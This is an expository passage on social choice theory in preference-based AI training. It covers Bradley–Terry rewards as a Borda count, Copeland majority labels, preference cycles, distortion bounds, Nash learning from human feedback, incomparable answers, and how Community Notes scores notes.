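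Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any exactly strategyproof training method, meaning one that no rater can manipulate, can in the worst case deliver only 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, where *k* is the number of raters. The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. A strategyproof method must follow one rater's preferences, choose between two fixed outputs, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds. If it follows one of 100 raters, it may choose an output that only this rater values, even when another output is worth nearly as much to all 100.

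They therefore settle for approximate honesty, and add an assumption described below. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make that rater's answers most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the answers don't rule out.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and repeat this for every combination of weights within those ranges.
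4. Score each possible way for the chatbot to behave by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it, and choose the behavior with the highest score.

The last step makes the method pessimistic, since it avoids behavior that looks good only because of a lucky estimate. The guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms, are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{welfare lost} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

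Here *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater. The factor κ is large when a rater's comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviors poorly, and κ* measures the same thing for the best behavior alone. Four times as many comparisons from each rater would halve the possible gain from lying. The second part of the welfare loss also falls with more comparisons, but it grows with the number of raters. If the company doubled the number of raters, it would need four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part of the loss steady.

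The first part of the loss comes from using a median where welfare depends on the mean. The proof assumes that the median and mean converge as raters are added, which is true when opinions are spread evenly around the mean but false when they are lopsided. If 60 per cent of raters give warmth a weight of −0.1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, however many raters there are. The algorithm would make the chatbot as cold as possible, even though the majority only slightly dislikes warmth.

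Because the algorithm takes the median one feature at a time, the outcome also depends on which features serve as coordinates. Suppose three raters' weights for length and warmth are (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The median is −1 for both features, so the algorithm selects short, cold answers. A second analyst instead uses the sum and difference of the two weights as coordinates. The sums are −2, 1 and 1, with a median of 1, and the differences are 0, 3 and −3, with a median of 0. A sum of 1 and a difference of 0 mean a weight of 0.5 for each feature, so the algorithm now selects long, warm answers. Rotating the axes, which left every predicted rating unchanged in the previous section, therefore reverses the decision here.

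The guarantees also assume that a chatbot can set each feature independently, for instance by making its replies as warm as possible without making them longer. Each feature is then like a separate vote on its own axis, so the one-dimensional result still applies. In practice, features often conflict with one another, so this assumption does not always hold.

Repeated feedback raises a different problem. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) models raters who give feedback over many rounds and want as much influence as possible. Under a median rule, only the middle rater has any influence, so everyone tries to guess where the middle will be, and they all end up reporting the same number whatever they think. This doesn't contradict Moulin, whose voters care about the outcome and not about whether their own report decided it.

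Hao and Duan's remedy is to reduce a rater's weight after each round according to how far their report was from what customers turned out to prefer. Raters then do best by reporting honestly, and weight gradually shifts to the more accurate ones, which never happens with a plain average. But the reports have to be checked against something, and on assisted dying that could only be what most customers like. A rater with a minority view would lose influence for holding it.

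### Learning a newcomer's tastes from a few answers

Learning each user's preferences separately takes a lot of data. A language model represents an answer as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and a separate model for each user would have to estimate a weight for every number. Chen and colleagues avoid this by modeling each user as a mixture of typical users, so a newcomer's comparisons are only needed to estimate the shares in the mixture. Because the shares add up to one, a mixture of two typical users has only one number to learn, the newcomer's position on the axis between them.

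In a simplified version of the method, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed per existing user grows with *K*, the number of typical users. Earlier theory had it growing with *D*, the length of the list. For newcomers, they bound the extra prediction error by roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where *N* is the number of existing users and *m* is the number of comparisons the newcomer makes. The first part reflects how well the system has learned what users have in common, and only more existing users can reduce it. If *D* is 1,000, *D*² is a million, so the guarantee is most useful to services with a very large number of users. The second part reflects how well the system has placed this particular newcomer. It is small after a few comparisons if *K* is small.

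Chen and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with two typical users. After ten comparisons from each newcomer, it predicted 91.6 per cent of their choices, compared with 92.8 per cent for users in the training data. An earlier personalised method that treats all newcomers alike predicted about 55 per cent.

The test was easy, however, because preferences in this version of the dataset depended only on length. The majority liked longer summaries and the minority liked shorter ones, and ten comparisons are plenty to tell which group someone belongs to. On people's real choices between AI-generated images, using one typical user was enough to beat the previous best method, a result Chen and colleagues attribute partly to strict rubrics.

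Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system will misplace a newcomer who isn't a mixture of the typical users. Suppose the typical users are Alice and Dan, at opposite ends of the axis from facts to verdict, with the two-sided survey in the middle. Nobody on the line between them likes the survey least. If Carol does, the system has no position that fits her, even after she answers a thousand comparisons.

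Kang (2026) finds in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that models of this kind can learn efficiently only if existing users' weights, taken together, cover every direction that could change somebody's best answer. If every user valued directness and warmth in the same ratio, the system could learn from their choices how answers score on that blend, but not how they score on each feature separately.

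If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate makes a limited total error, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the total error of every learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. In Kang's simulation with ten varied users and ten features, most of the errors came early in a run of 400,000 rounds.

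A single axis passes this test easily, because one user who cares about it is enough. But Kang's theorem can't justify choosing one axis over three, because it takes the number of features as given and assumes that each user's best answer is clearly better than the runner-up. Kang also describes the evidence for personalisation as mixed, since some studies find that a single model for everybody does as well as personalised models or better.

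A company choosing one output for everyone may not need to learn any individual's tastes. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the output with the highest average value, even when outputs have many features. The company asks different people different questions and uses the share choosing each answer to work out the average weight people put on each feature. The proof assumes that value is a weighted sum of features and that the company can find a pair of outputs whose features differ in any direction it wants to test.

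One comparison per person isn't enough to show how much people disagree. One population might consist of two equal camps with exactly opposite tastes, while another has tastes spread evenly in all directions. Every question would split both populations fifty-fifty. Asking each person two questions would distinguish them, because in the first population a person's first answer predicts their second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of tastes. Companies could often get such data just by recording which answers came from the same person, which many datasets leave out.

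The number of people required still grows with the number of features, so a single axis would save some data. But it saves the most data when a system has to place each user individually, and the argument from stability doesn't apply in that case.

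## What a single reward score assumes

When developers fit a reward model, they usually assume that each output has a true quality and that people's comparisons are noisy measurements of it. But if people disagree about how a chatbot should discuss assisted dying, there is no true quality to measure. The score then depends on how the fitting procedure weighs one person's preferences against another's, so the procedure acts as a voting rule, although nobody chose it for that purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends this point to every training objective based on preferences, since each one implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions.

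### The voting rule in the Bradley–Terry model

For the Bradley–Terry model, the rule is a version of the Borda count. An output's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank outputs in the same order as their Borda scores if developers compare every pair of outputs for a prompt equally often and nothing restricts the score each output can have.

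The fit minimises the total penalty for wrong predictions. If we raise the score of output *y* very slightly, the penalty falls in proportion to

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \Big[ P(y \succ z) - \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) \Big]$$

where *z* runs over the other outputs. The first term is the share of people who actually prefer *y* to *z*, and the second is the share the model predicts. At the best fit no small change can help, so the sum must be zero for every output:

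$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The left-hand side is *y*'s Borda score times the number of alternatives. The model therefore matches each output's average win rate, even if it mispredicts every individual pair.

Adding ½ to both sides counts an output's comparison with itself as half a win. The right-hand side becomes the sum of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) over all outputs *z*, including *y*. This sum is the same function of *r*(*y*) for every output, and it always rises with *r*(*y*). So an output has a higher reward score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

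The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and several people rediscovered it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied the result to RLHF.

### Five users on one axis

The 60–40 split from the previous section can be represented by five users ranking three defaults: *a* (facts only), *b* (arguments on both sides) and *c* (a verdict). Three users rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. These preferences are single-peaked, and the median user's favourite, *a*, beats each of the other defaults by three votes to two.

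The Borda scores give a different winner:

- *a* gets 60 per cent against *b* and 60 per cent against *c*, so its score is 0.6.
- *b* gets 40 per cent against *a* and 100 per cent against *c*, so its score is 0.7.
- *c* gets 40 per cent against *a* and nothing against *b*, so its score is 0.2.

If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to these shares and set the score of *c* to zero, *b* scores about 1.55 and *a* about 1.24.

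| Comparison | Users who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 60% | 42% |
| *a* against *c* | 60% | 78% |
| *b* against *c* | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong winner between *a* and *b* because it must match each option's average using only one number per option. Training then magnifies the mistake. If the chatbot starts out giving all three answers equally often and developers train it with a light penalty for drifting from that starting point (β = 10 in the earlier notation), it ends up giving *b* about 95 per cent of the time.

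So a reward score won't necessarily produce the median outcome, even when users' preferences fit one axis perfectly. The argument from stability can therefore justify a reward model only if developers also find that axis and pick the median on it.

The order of *a* and *b* also depends on how often *c* appears in the comparisons, although *c* loses to both. If developers draw the answers they compare at random, *b* comes first when *c* makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and *a* comes first when *c* makes up less. A language model that produces many slightly different verdicts could reverse the order without anybody's preferences changing. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but somebody has to decide which answers count as near-duplicates.

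One defence of the reward model is that *b* is nobody's last choice, while two of the five users like *a* least. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over ones with a narrow majority and strong opposition. That's an attractive property in a default for millions of people, though the usual complaint is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Which answer is better here depends on how strongly the users feel, which their rankings don't show. If the three who favour *a* barely prefer it and the other two can't stand it, *b* is better. If the three strongly prefer *a* and the other two only mildly dislike it, *a* is better.

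Developers who want the majority winner can get it by changing the labels. For each pair, they ask several people and record only what the majority said. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that an unrestricted fit to such labels ranks outputs by how many head-to-head majorities they win. This is the Copeland rule, named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland. In the example, *a* wins two contests, *b* wins one and *c* wins none, so *a* is first again. (The fit could always improve by spreading these scores further apart, so developers need a penalty on large scores to get finite numbers.)

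Halpern and colleagues note that many companies already reduce comparisons to majority votes because they assume the minority's answers are noise. This discards the margins, so the unanimous preference for *b* over *c* counts no more than the three-to-two preference for *a* over *b*. The choice of how to clean the data therefore determines whether the chatbot gives *a* or *b*.

### Cycles and what the labels hide

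In the five-user example, any scores that put *a* above *b* above *c* agree with every majority, but the standard fit doesn't produce them. In other cases, no scores agree with every majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, if there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. Scores can't reproduce a cycle, as the first section explained. Without a cycle, the majorities form a consistent ranking, and we can assign scores that decrease from top to bottom. The result applies to any reward score, because agreeing with the majorities requires only the right order, not the right percentages.

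The previous section mentioned the paper's claim that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. The bound is

$$P(\text{some cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where *n* is the number of answers and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are positive constants. It holds for three or more people who each pick a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. It also holds in a less uniform model, in which each answer has a weight and each person builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time, with heavier answers more likely to come out early. The weights must stay within fixed limits as answers are added.

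Under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of answers, *n*, grows. With three people, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it.

The assumption that people form their rankings independently is the weak point. Real users share reasons, which makes their rankings alike, so only data on users can show how often cycles occur.

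Xiao and colleagues, who also proved these results about cycles, argue that reward models nonetheless work so well in practice because companies save money by having only one person label each pair. With a single voter, every recorded preference is unanimous, so counting average win rates is the same as counting wins, and Borda and Copeland agree. If one output wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model gives it the highest score.

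But the output that wins the recorded comparisons may not be the one most users prefer. Suppose a company shows each pair in the five-user example to one user, picked at random each time. The labels make *a* the winner 36 per cent of the time and *b* the winner 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the labels form a cycle and all three options get the same score, even though the users' majority preferences don't form a cycle. The theorem therefore shows that the fit is faithful to its labels, but not necessarily to users. Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior largely incidental, and recommend majority labels for companies that can afford to have several people label each pair.

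### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

So far, every output has had its own freely adjustable score. Real reward models have to score outputs nobody has rated, so they compute the score from an output's features instead. Changing how a feature counts for one output then changes how it counts for all the others.

A basic requirement for a voting rule is that if everybody prefers one output to another, the preferred output ranks higher. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry model fitted to people's full rankings meets this requirement because it orders outputs the same way as the Borda count, which also meets it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the requirement can fail when the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of features. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of other loss functions.

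Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give the clearest explanation of why this happens. They start with a single user and a limit on the total size of the weights, which acts as a budget. Suppose the features are directness and warmth, and this user values a point of directness at 0.5 and a point of warmth at 1. There are three answers:

- X is one point more direct than Y and equally warm.
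- Z is 0.1 points less direct than Y and 0.1 points warmer.

The only user values X at 0.5, Z at 0.05 and Y at 0, and so prefers Z to Y. Both comparisons involving X depend mostly on a large difference in directness, while Z and Y hardly differ. If the weight vector must have length 1, the best fit puts almost all the weight on directness, with weights of about 1.00 for directness and 0.06 for warmth. Z's small loss of directness then outweighs its small gain in warmth, so the model wrongly ranks Y above Z.

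Without the limit, the fit could increase both weights until it reproduced this user's ranking. With several users, however, disagreement also limits the weights. If some users prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, a large gap between the two scores makes the model badly wrong about one group, so the fit keeps the weights small. The small weights then mostly reflect common comparisons and large differences, and the model can fail to reproduce a small difference that all users agree on.

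The problem remains with richer models. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for reward functions that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, as long as the networks' parameters have suitable limits. The problem also remains with majority labels, since Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that depends only on which side has the majority must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference.

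Choosing which pairs to compare can help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove, in an idealised setting, that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount. Even then, the reward can contradict a majority ranking.

Millions of users rarely all agree, so this problem may seldom arise among them. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that it becomes more pressing when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and avoiding toxicity. An answer could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

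In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often such reversals happen with real rankings. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for small groups. In each group, five people ranked four statements. The researchers fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to the rankings from 500 groups at a time, using 768 features from a language model. The reward reversed 2.2 per cent of unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of other majority preferences. Their own method, which penalises each reversal directly, reduced these rates to 0.4 and 1.7 per cent.

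These are reversals of the same rankings the researchers fitted, so the improvement may not carry over to new statements. Companies usually train the features along with the weights, which should make reversals rarer. Still, the experiment suggests that contradicting a majority is a much more common failure than contradicting everybody.

### How much average value comparisons can lose

Someone might accept all this and say that a company should care about how satisfied users are on average, not about majorities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, test reward models against that goal. Each user *i* in their model values every answer *y* at some number *u<sub>i</sub>*(*y*) between 0 and 1, and compares answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

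$$P_i(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))\big)$$

The number *η* describes how reliably people pick what they value more. When *η* is 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over a worthless one more than 99 per cent of the time, but an answer worth 0.1 only 62 per cent of the time. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a larger *η* makes comparisons more reliable about the order of a user's preferences but less informative about their strength.

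The distortion of a training method is the best average value that anyone could achieve by knowing users' true values, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when *η* is 5, and close to *η*/2 when *η* is large.

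The proof uses an example in which comparisons cannot identify the best answer. Suppose *η* is 5. About 20 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80 per cent value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special answer, while the majority leans only slightly against it. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits evenly and the data do not show which answer is special. But the special answer has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

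Asking each person two questions could in principle reveal the special answer, because we would know which replies came from the same person. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method, such as Borda, that gives little probability to an answer that loses all its head-to-head contests.

For Bradley–Terry rewards without a penalty for drifting, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of the limit (about 6.4 when *η* is 5), and that for large *η* it is at least about *η*, which is twice the best possible. They add that this affects the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, so its top model might serve the average user much worse than a lower-ranked one.

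The worst case is far worse when training has to keep the chatbot close to its starting point, as it normally does. We can put numbers on Gölz and colleagues' example by setting *η* to 10 and calling the three answers popular, decent and niche. Nearly all users value them at 1, 0.1 and 0 respectively, but three in every 10,000 value the niche answer at 1 and the others at 0. Almost every comparison the company collects includes the popular answer, which nearly always wins. Because of those few users, the niche answer beats it 0.035 per cent of the time, while the decent answer beats it 0.027 per cent of the time, so the niche answer gets a higher reward than the decent one.

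That would be harmless if the chatbot could give the popular answer, but the starting model may almost never produce it, and the limit on drifting may keep it rare. The trained chatbot then gives the niche answer rather than the decent one, even though the niche answer is worth about 300 times less on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion in cases like this can grow exponentially with *η*. If the company doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently, the distortion may be unbounded.

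These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how common they are. The exponential loss requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the chatbot can give, which companies can reduce by collecting comparisons of the chatbot's own outputs. The milder losses are harder to avoid because they come from asking people which answer they prefer but not how strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives a similar example, in which a reward model undervalued information about Pell Grants (US federal grants for low-income students) because only a few students cared about it a lot.

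### Nash learning from human feedback

Since the trouble starts when developers turn comparisons into scores, they could stop doing that. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, trains a chatbot on the comparisons themselves. It has two main steps:

1. Train a model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first.
2. Have two versions of the chatbot play a game in which each tries to give the answer that more people prefer, and train towards the point where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

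That point is a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. In symbols, the method looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where *π* and *π′* are two ways of answering, and *P*(*π* ≻ *π′*) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from the first to an answer from the second. A way of answering may involve chance, such as giving *a* half the time and *b* the other half. Because both players have the same options, the equilibrium gets at least 50 per cent against every alternative. With a fixed list of answers and no drift penalty, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a method that Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s.

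Majority votes among Alice, Bob and Carol form a cycle in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each by two to one. A chatbot that always gives *a* gets only a third of the votes against one that always gives *c*, and always giving *b* or *c* likewise loses to another answer. If the chatbot gives each answer a third of the time, it averages half the votes against any fixed answer. Against *a*, for example, it ties when it gives *a*, gets a third of the votes when it gives *b*, and gets two thirds when it gives *c*, which averages to a half. This equal mixture is the equilibrium, and no majority prefers a fixed answer to it.

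A Bradley–Terry reward also treats the three answers equally here, because their Borda scores tie. But if *c*'s majority over *a* grows slightly, *c* gets the highest Borda score, and a chatbot trained hard enough on this reward gives *c* nearly every time. Under Nash learning, the same change shifts the mixture only slightly, towards *b*, because *b* beats *c*.

With the five users, Nash learning always gives *a*, because *a* beats both alternatives. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, without ties or a drift penalty, the method mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner (an answer that beats every rival). The paper presents this mixing as a way of preserving minority preferences, but when one answer does beat every rival, even by 51 to 49, the method always gives that answer and the preferences of the other 49 per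 cent have no effect. Xiao and colleagues suggest that in such cases, if three people in five prefer one of two answers, the chatbot should give it 60 per cent of the time.

Nash learning does as well as any method can on average value. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the limit for one comparison per user, whichever pairs the company compares and however close the chatbot must stay to its starting point. Typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and found that Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. Their own version, which can give different groups different answers, reduced this to 1.08.

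A mixture also has a drawback when the decision is meant to be shared. Two people who ask the same question about assisted dying may get different kinds of answer purely by chance. Alice, Bob and Carol would each get their favourite a third of the time, whereas a chatbot that knew who was asking could give it to them every time. A mixture makes most sense where users must share a rule and no fixed rule is stable.

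### Whether any two answers can be compared

Nash learning allows a group's preferences to be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, but it still assumes that any two outcomes can be compared. A reward score also assumes that a single scale ranks all outcomes, so that for any two, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Many philosophers reject this assumption, and their objection applies to one person's preferences as much as to a group's.

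A person can think that neither of two answers is better without thinking they are equally good. Suppose a frightened patient asks a chatbot about a diagnosis. Answer A gives the survival statistics in full, while answer B offers comfort and leaves the statistics until the patient asks. Someone who cares about both honesty and kindness may think neither answer is better. Now suppose a third answer, A+, slightly improves on A by laying out the statistics more clearly. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B, because it is better than A. Yet the same person may still think that neither A+ nor B is better.

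The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this small-improvement argument to defend a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Others conclude that the two answers can't be compared at all. Economists would say the person's preferences are incomplete. More cautiously, perhaps one answer is better and we can't tell which, or perhaps, as John Broome has argued, "better" is too vague to settle the case.

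Whichever reading is right, a reward model ranks responses even where raters have no preference between them. Suppose raters must always choose, and 95 per cent pick A+ over A, but they split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. The best Bradley–Terry fit scores A+ about 0.66 points above B and A about 0.66 points below it. It therefore predicts that 66 per cent of raters will prefer A+ to B, although they have no such preference. If a chatbot starts out giving A+ and B equally often, training with β = 10 makes it give A+ more than 99 per cent of the time.

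Peter Eckersley took the objection further in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). Ethicists have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations, which may differ in size and in how well people live, satisfies a handful of principles that most of us find compelling. Eckersley argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives therefore shouldn't have a single objective function in the strict mathematical sense. They could instead use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs undecided, or spread their confidence over several complete rankings.

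*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a utility score neglects values that people can't trade off against one another, and that preferences leave out the reasons behind them. It proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards.

The obvious reply is that the chatbot has to choose anyway, because the patient is waiting for an answer. An observer could describe whatever it says as the answer it ranked first, so a developer may as well set the ranking openly. Another argument is that gaps in preferences are dangerous. Someone who has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, might swap A+ for B and then B for A, and end up with A, which is plainly worse than A+.

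Amartya Sen answers the first point with the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Sen points out that the ass can choose without ranking the haystacks, because it only needs to see that either is better than starving. On this view, a reasonable choice is one that isn't worse than any other available option, and there may be several. A person can also avoid the harmful swaps without a complete ranking, by refusing to accept anything worse than an option they have already given up.

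Sen seems right that having to choose between options doesn't show that one is better. But if a partial ranking leaves most pairs of answers undecided, somebody still has to pick among them, and that choice may get less scrutiny than a published score would. The case for a partial ranking is strongest when it rules out many bad answers and leaves a few good ones that the patient could choose from.

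Developers could use the small-improvement test to find out how often raters can't compare two answers. If raters call two answers tied, developers can improve one slightly and ask again. The improvement should break a real tie, so raters who still call the answers tied probably can't compare them. A "tie" button alone wouldn't be enough, because raters would press it both for equal answers and for answers they can't compare.

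## How many dimensions users' preferences have

Whether one axis is enough for real users is an empirical question, but studies that seem to answer it often count different things. The outputs being compared, the reasons for preferring one output to another, and any differences in what people want can each have a different number of dimensions. Only the last of these numbers shows whether users disagree along one axis.

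### What people want from chatbots

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, suggest why each rater had preferred the winning answer in 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then grouped the resulting 4,469 different reasons into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1 per cent of the comparisons, and these cover more than 89 per cent of the original reasons. Clarity came up in 48 per cent of comparisons, thoroughness in 39 per cent and accuracy in 29 per cent. The number of categories depends partly on the researchers' choice of cut-off, since a lower one would have left more than 21.

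To check the reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people 20 comparisons each, told them which answer somebody else had preferred, and asked them why. Participants could tick any of five specific reasons, one of which was GPT-4o's explanation for that choice, or "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's explanation more than 70 per cent of the time and "other" 8.35 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that the 21 categories cover over 90 per cent of real preferences. That seems too strong to me, because participants were guessing about a stranger's choice, and ticking a plausible reason is easier than noticing that one is missing.

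A list of reasons also doesn't show how people differ. If everybody likes clear answers, clarity can explain half of all choices even though users don't differ on it. Or suppose some users want thorough answers and others want concise ones. One axis is enough if these tastes are opposites, but we need two if some users want answers that are both thorough and concise. The method can't distinguish these cases because it treats each comparison separately. Chatbot Arena also included many weak models, which Vodrahalli and colleagues think partly explains the emphasis on clarity and accuracy. People comparing a good answer with a muddled one will mostly agree, whatever their tastes.

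In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured variation among outputs. They applied principal component analysis to the differences between a model's encodings of the preferred and rejected answers in 550,000 pairs. This method finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can then serve as a reward score.

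With the smaller of the two reward models, the top direction alone picked the preferred answer 73.5 per cent of the time on a general benchmark, about the same as an ordinary single-score reward model (73.3 per cent). The single score did much worse on some specific qualities. For example, it picked the more user-friendly answer 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the best of the top 100 directions did so 79.8 per cent of the time. Given five examples of each quality, a weighted combination of 100 directions averaged 90 per cent across five qualities, compared with 71 per cent for the single score. Using more than 100 directions added little.

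But random directions, weighted in the same way, averaged 85 per cent, so most of the improvement came from having many scores and a few examples for choosing among them. The result also doesn't mean that users differ in 100 ways, since one person with fixed tastes could care about all 100 directions.

Besides the named axes for films and moral dilemmas described earlier, Wojtowicz and colleagues produced 15 for chatbot answers, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. These cover 6.2 per cent of the variation among answers, about a seventh of what the best 15 directions could cover. Axes that cover little of the variation can still capture preferences, because answers vary in many ways that nobody cares about. For films, the ten named axes covered only 15 per cent of the variation but predicted people's choices about as well as the ten directions that covered the most. For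 moral dilemmas, the named axes predicted choices better. But the researchers didn't test the chatbot axes on people, and they had fixed the number at 15 in advance.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, came closer to measuring disagreement between people. They mainly study the choices of language models, but they also analysed human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. They model each choice as following one of several rankings of the potential victims, and estimate the rankings and how often each applies. One ranking accounts for 59 per cent of comparisons and favours children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another accounts for 26 per cent and favours doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. A third accounts for the remaining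 15 per cent.

A single pooled ranking would hide this split. But the percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people, and the same person might follow different rankings in different dilemmas. Three rankings also don't require three axes. Two opposed rankings, like Alice's and Dan's, can be the ends of one axis, and mixtures of three rankings fit inside a triangle, which has two dimensions. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the three rankings correspond to anything real.

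The most direct evidence on chatbot users is still the test by Eldagla and colleagues described earlier, in which one axis predicted users' new choices about as well as twenty did. That could mean that one axis is enough, or that the data were too sparse to reveal others. Distinguishing these explanations requires many judgments from each of a large number of people, which Community Notes has.

### How Community Notes decides what to publish

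Community Notes contributors write notes that correct a post on X or add context to it. New contributors can only rate other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful until enough of their ratings have matched X's eventual decisions. Until February 2022, X published a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) puts that share at 84 per cent. A group with enough members could meet that threshold without any support from its opponents.

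X then switched to a rule based on agreement between people who usually disagree. The rule uses the one-axis latent factor model described earlier, in which each note's item term measures its appeal to people anywhere on the axis. X publishes a note if this term is above 0.40 and the note passes further checks, such as having at least four helpful ratings from each side of the axis.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus* that once the raters' positions are known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point on a graph, with their position on the horizontal axis and their rating of the note on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's position. The line's height at the centre of the horizontal axis, minus the general level of all ratings, is the note's appeal.

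Suppose the general level is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and the model does not penalise large values. Nine raters at +0.5 rate a note helpful (1) and one rater at −0.5 rates it not helpful (0). The old rule would publish this note because 90 per cent of raters found it helpful. Under the new rule, the line runs from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5. Its height at the centre is 0.5, and subtracting the general level gives the note an appeal of 0.3. If the tenth rater had also found the note helpful, the line would be flat at 1 and the appeal would be 0.8.

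The real model does penalise large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on appeal as on position, so it tends to attribute a note's support to the raters' viewpoint when possible. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that X publishes only about 12 per cent of the notes that call a post misleading.

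They also checked what the axis represents in 13 countries. They placed X accounts on each country's main political divide based on which members of parliament the accounts follow, then compared these positions with those of the notes on the accounts' posts. Given two posts whose notes lie on opposite sides of X's axis, the posters' political positions correctly identify which post's notes are on which side about 81 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 73 per cent in Israel to 85 per cent in Poland. In the United States the axis is close to the left-right divide. In Japan and Brazil it also partly reflects hostility to elites and institutions.

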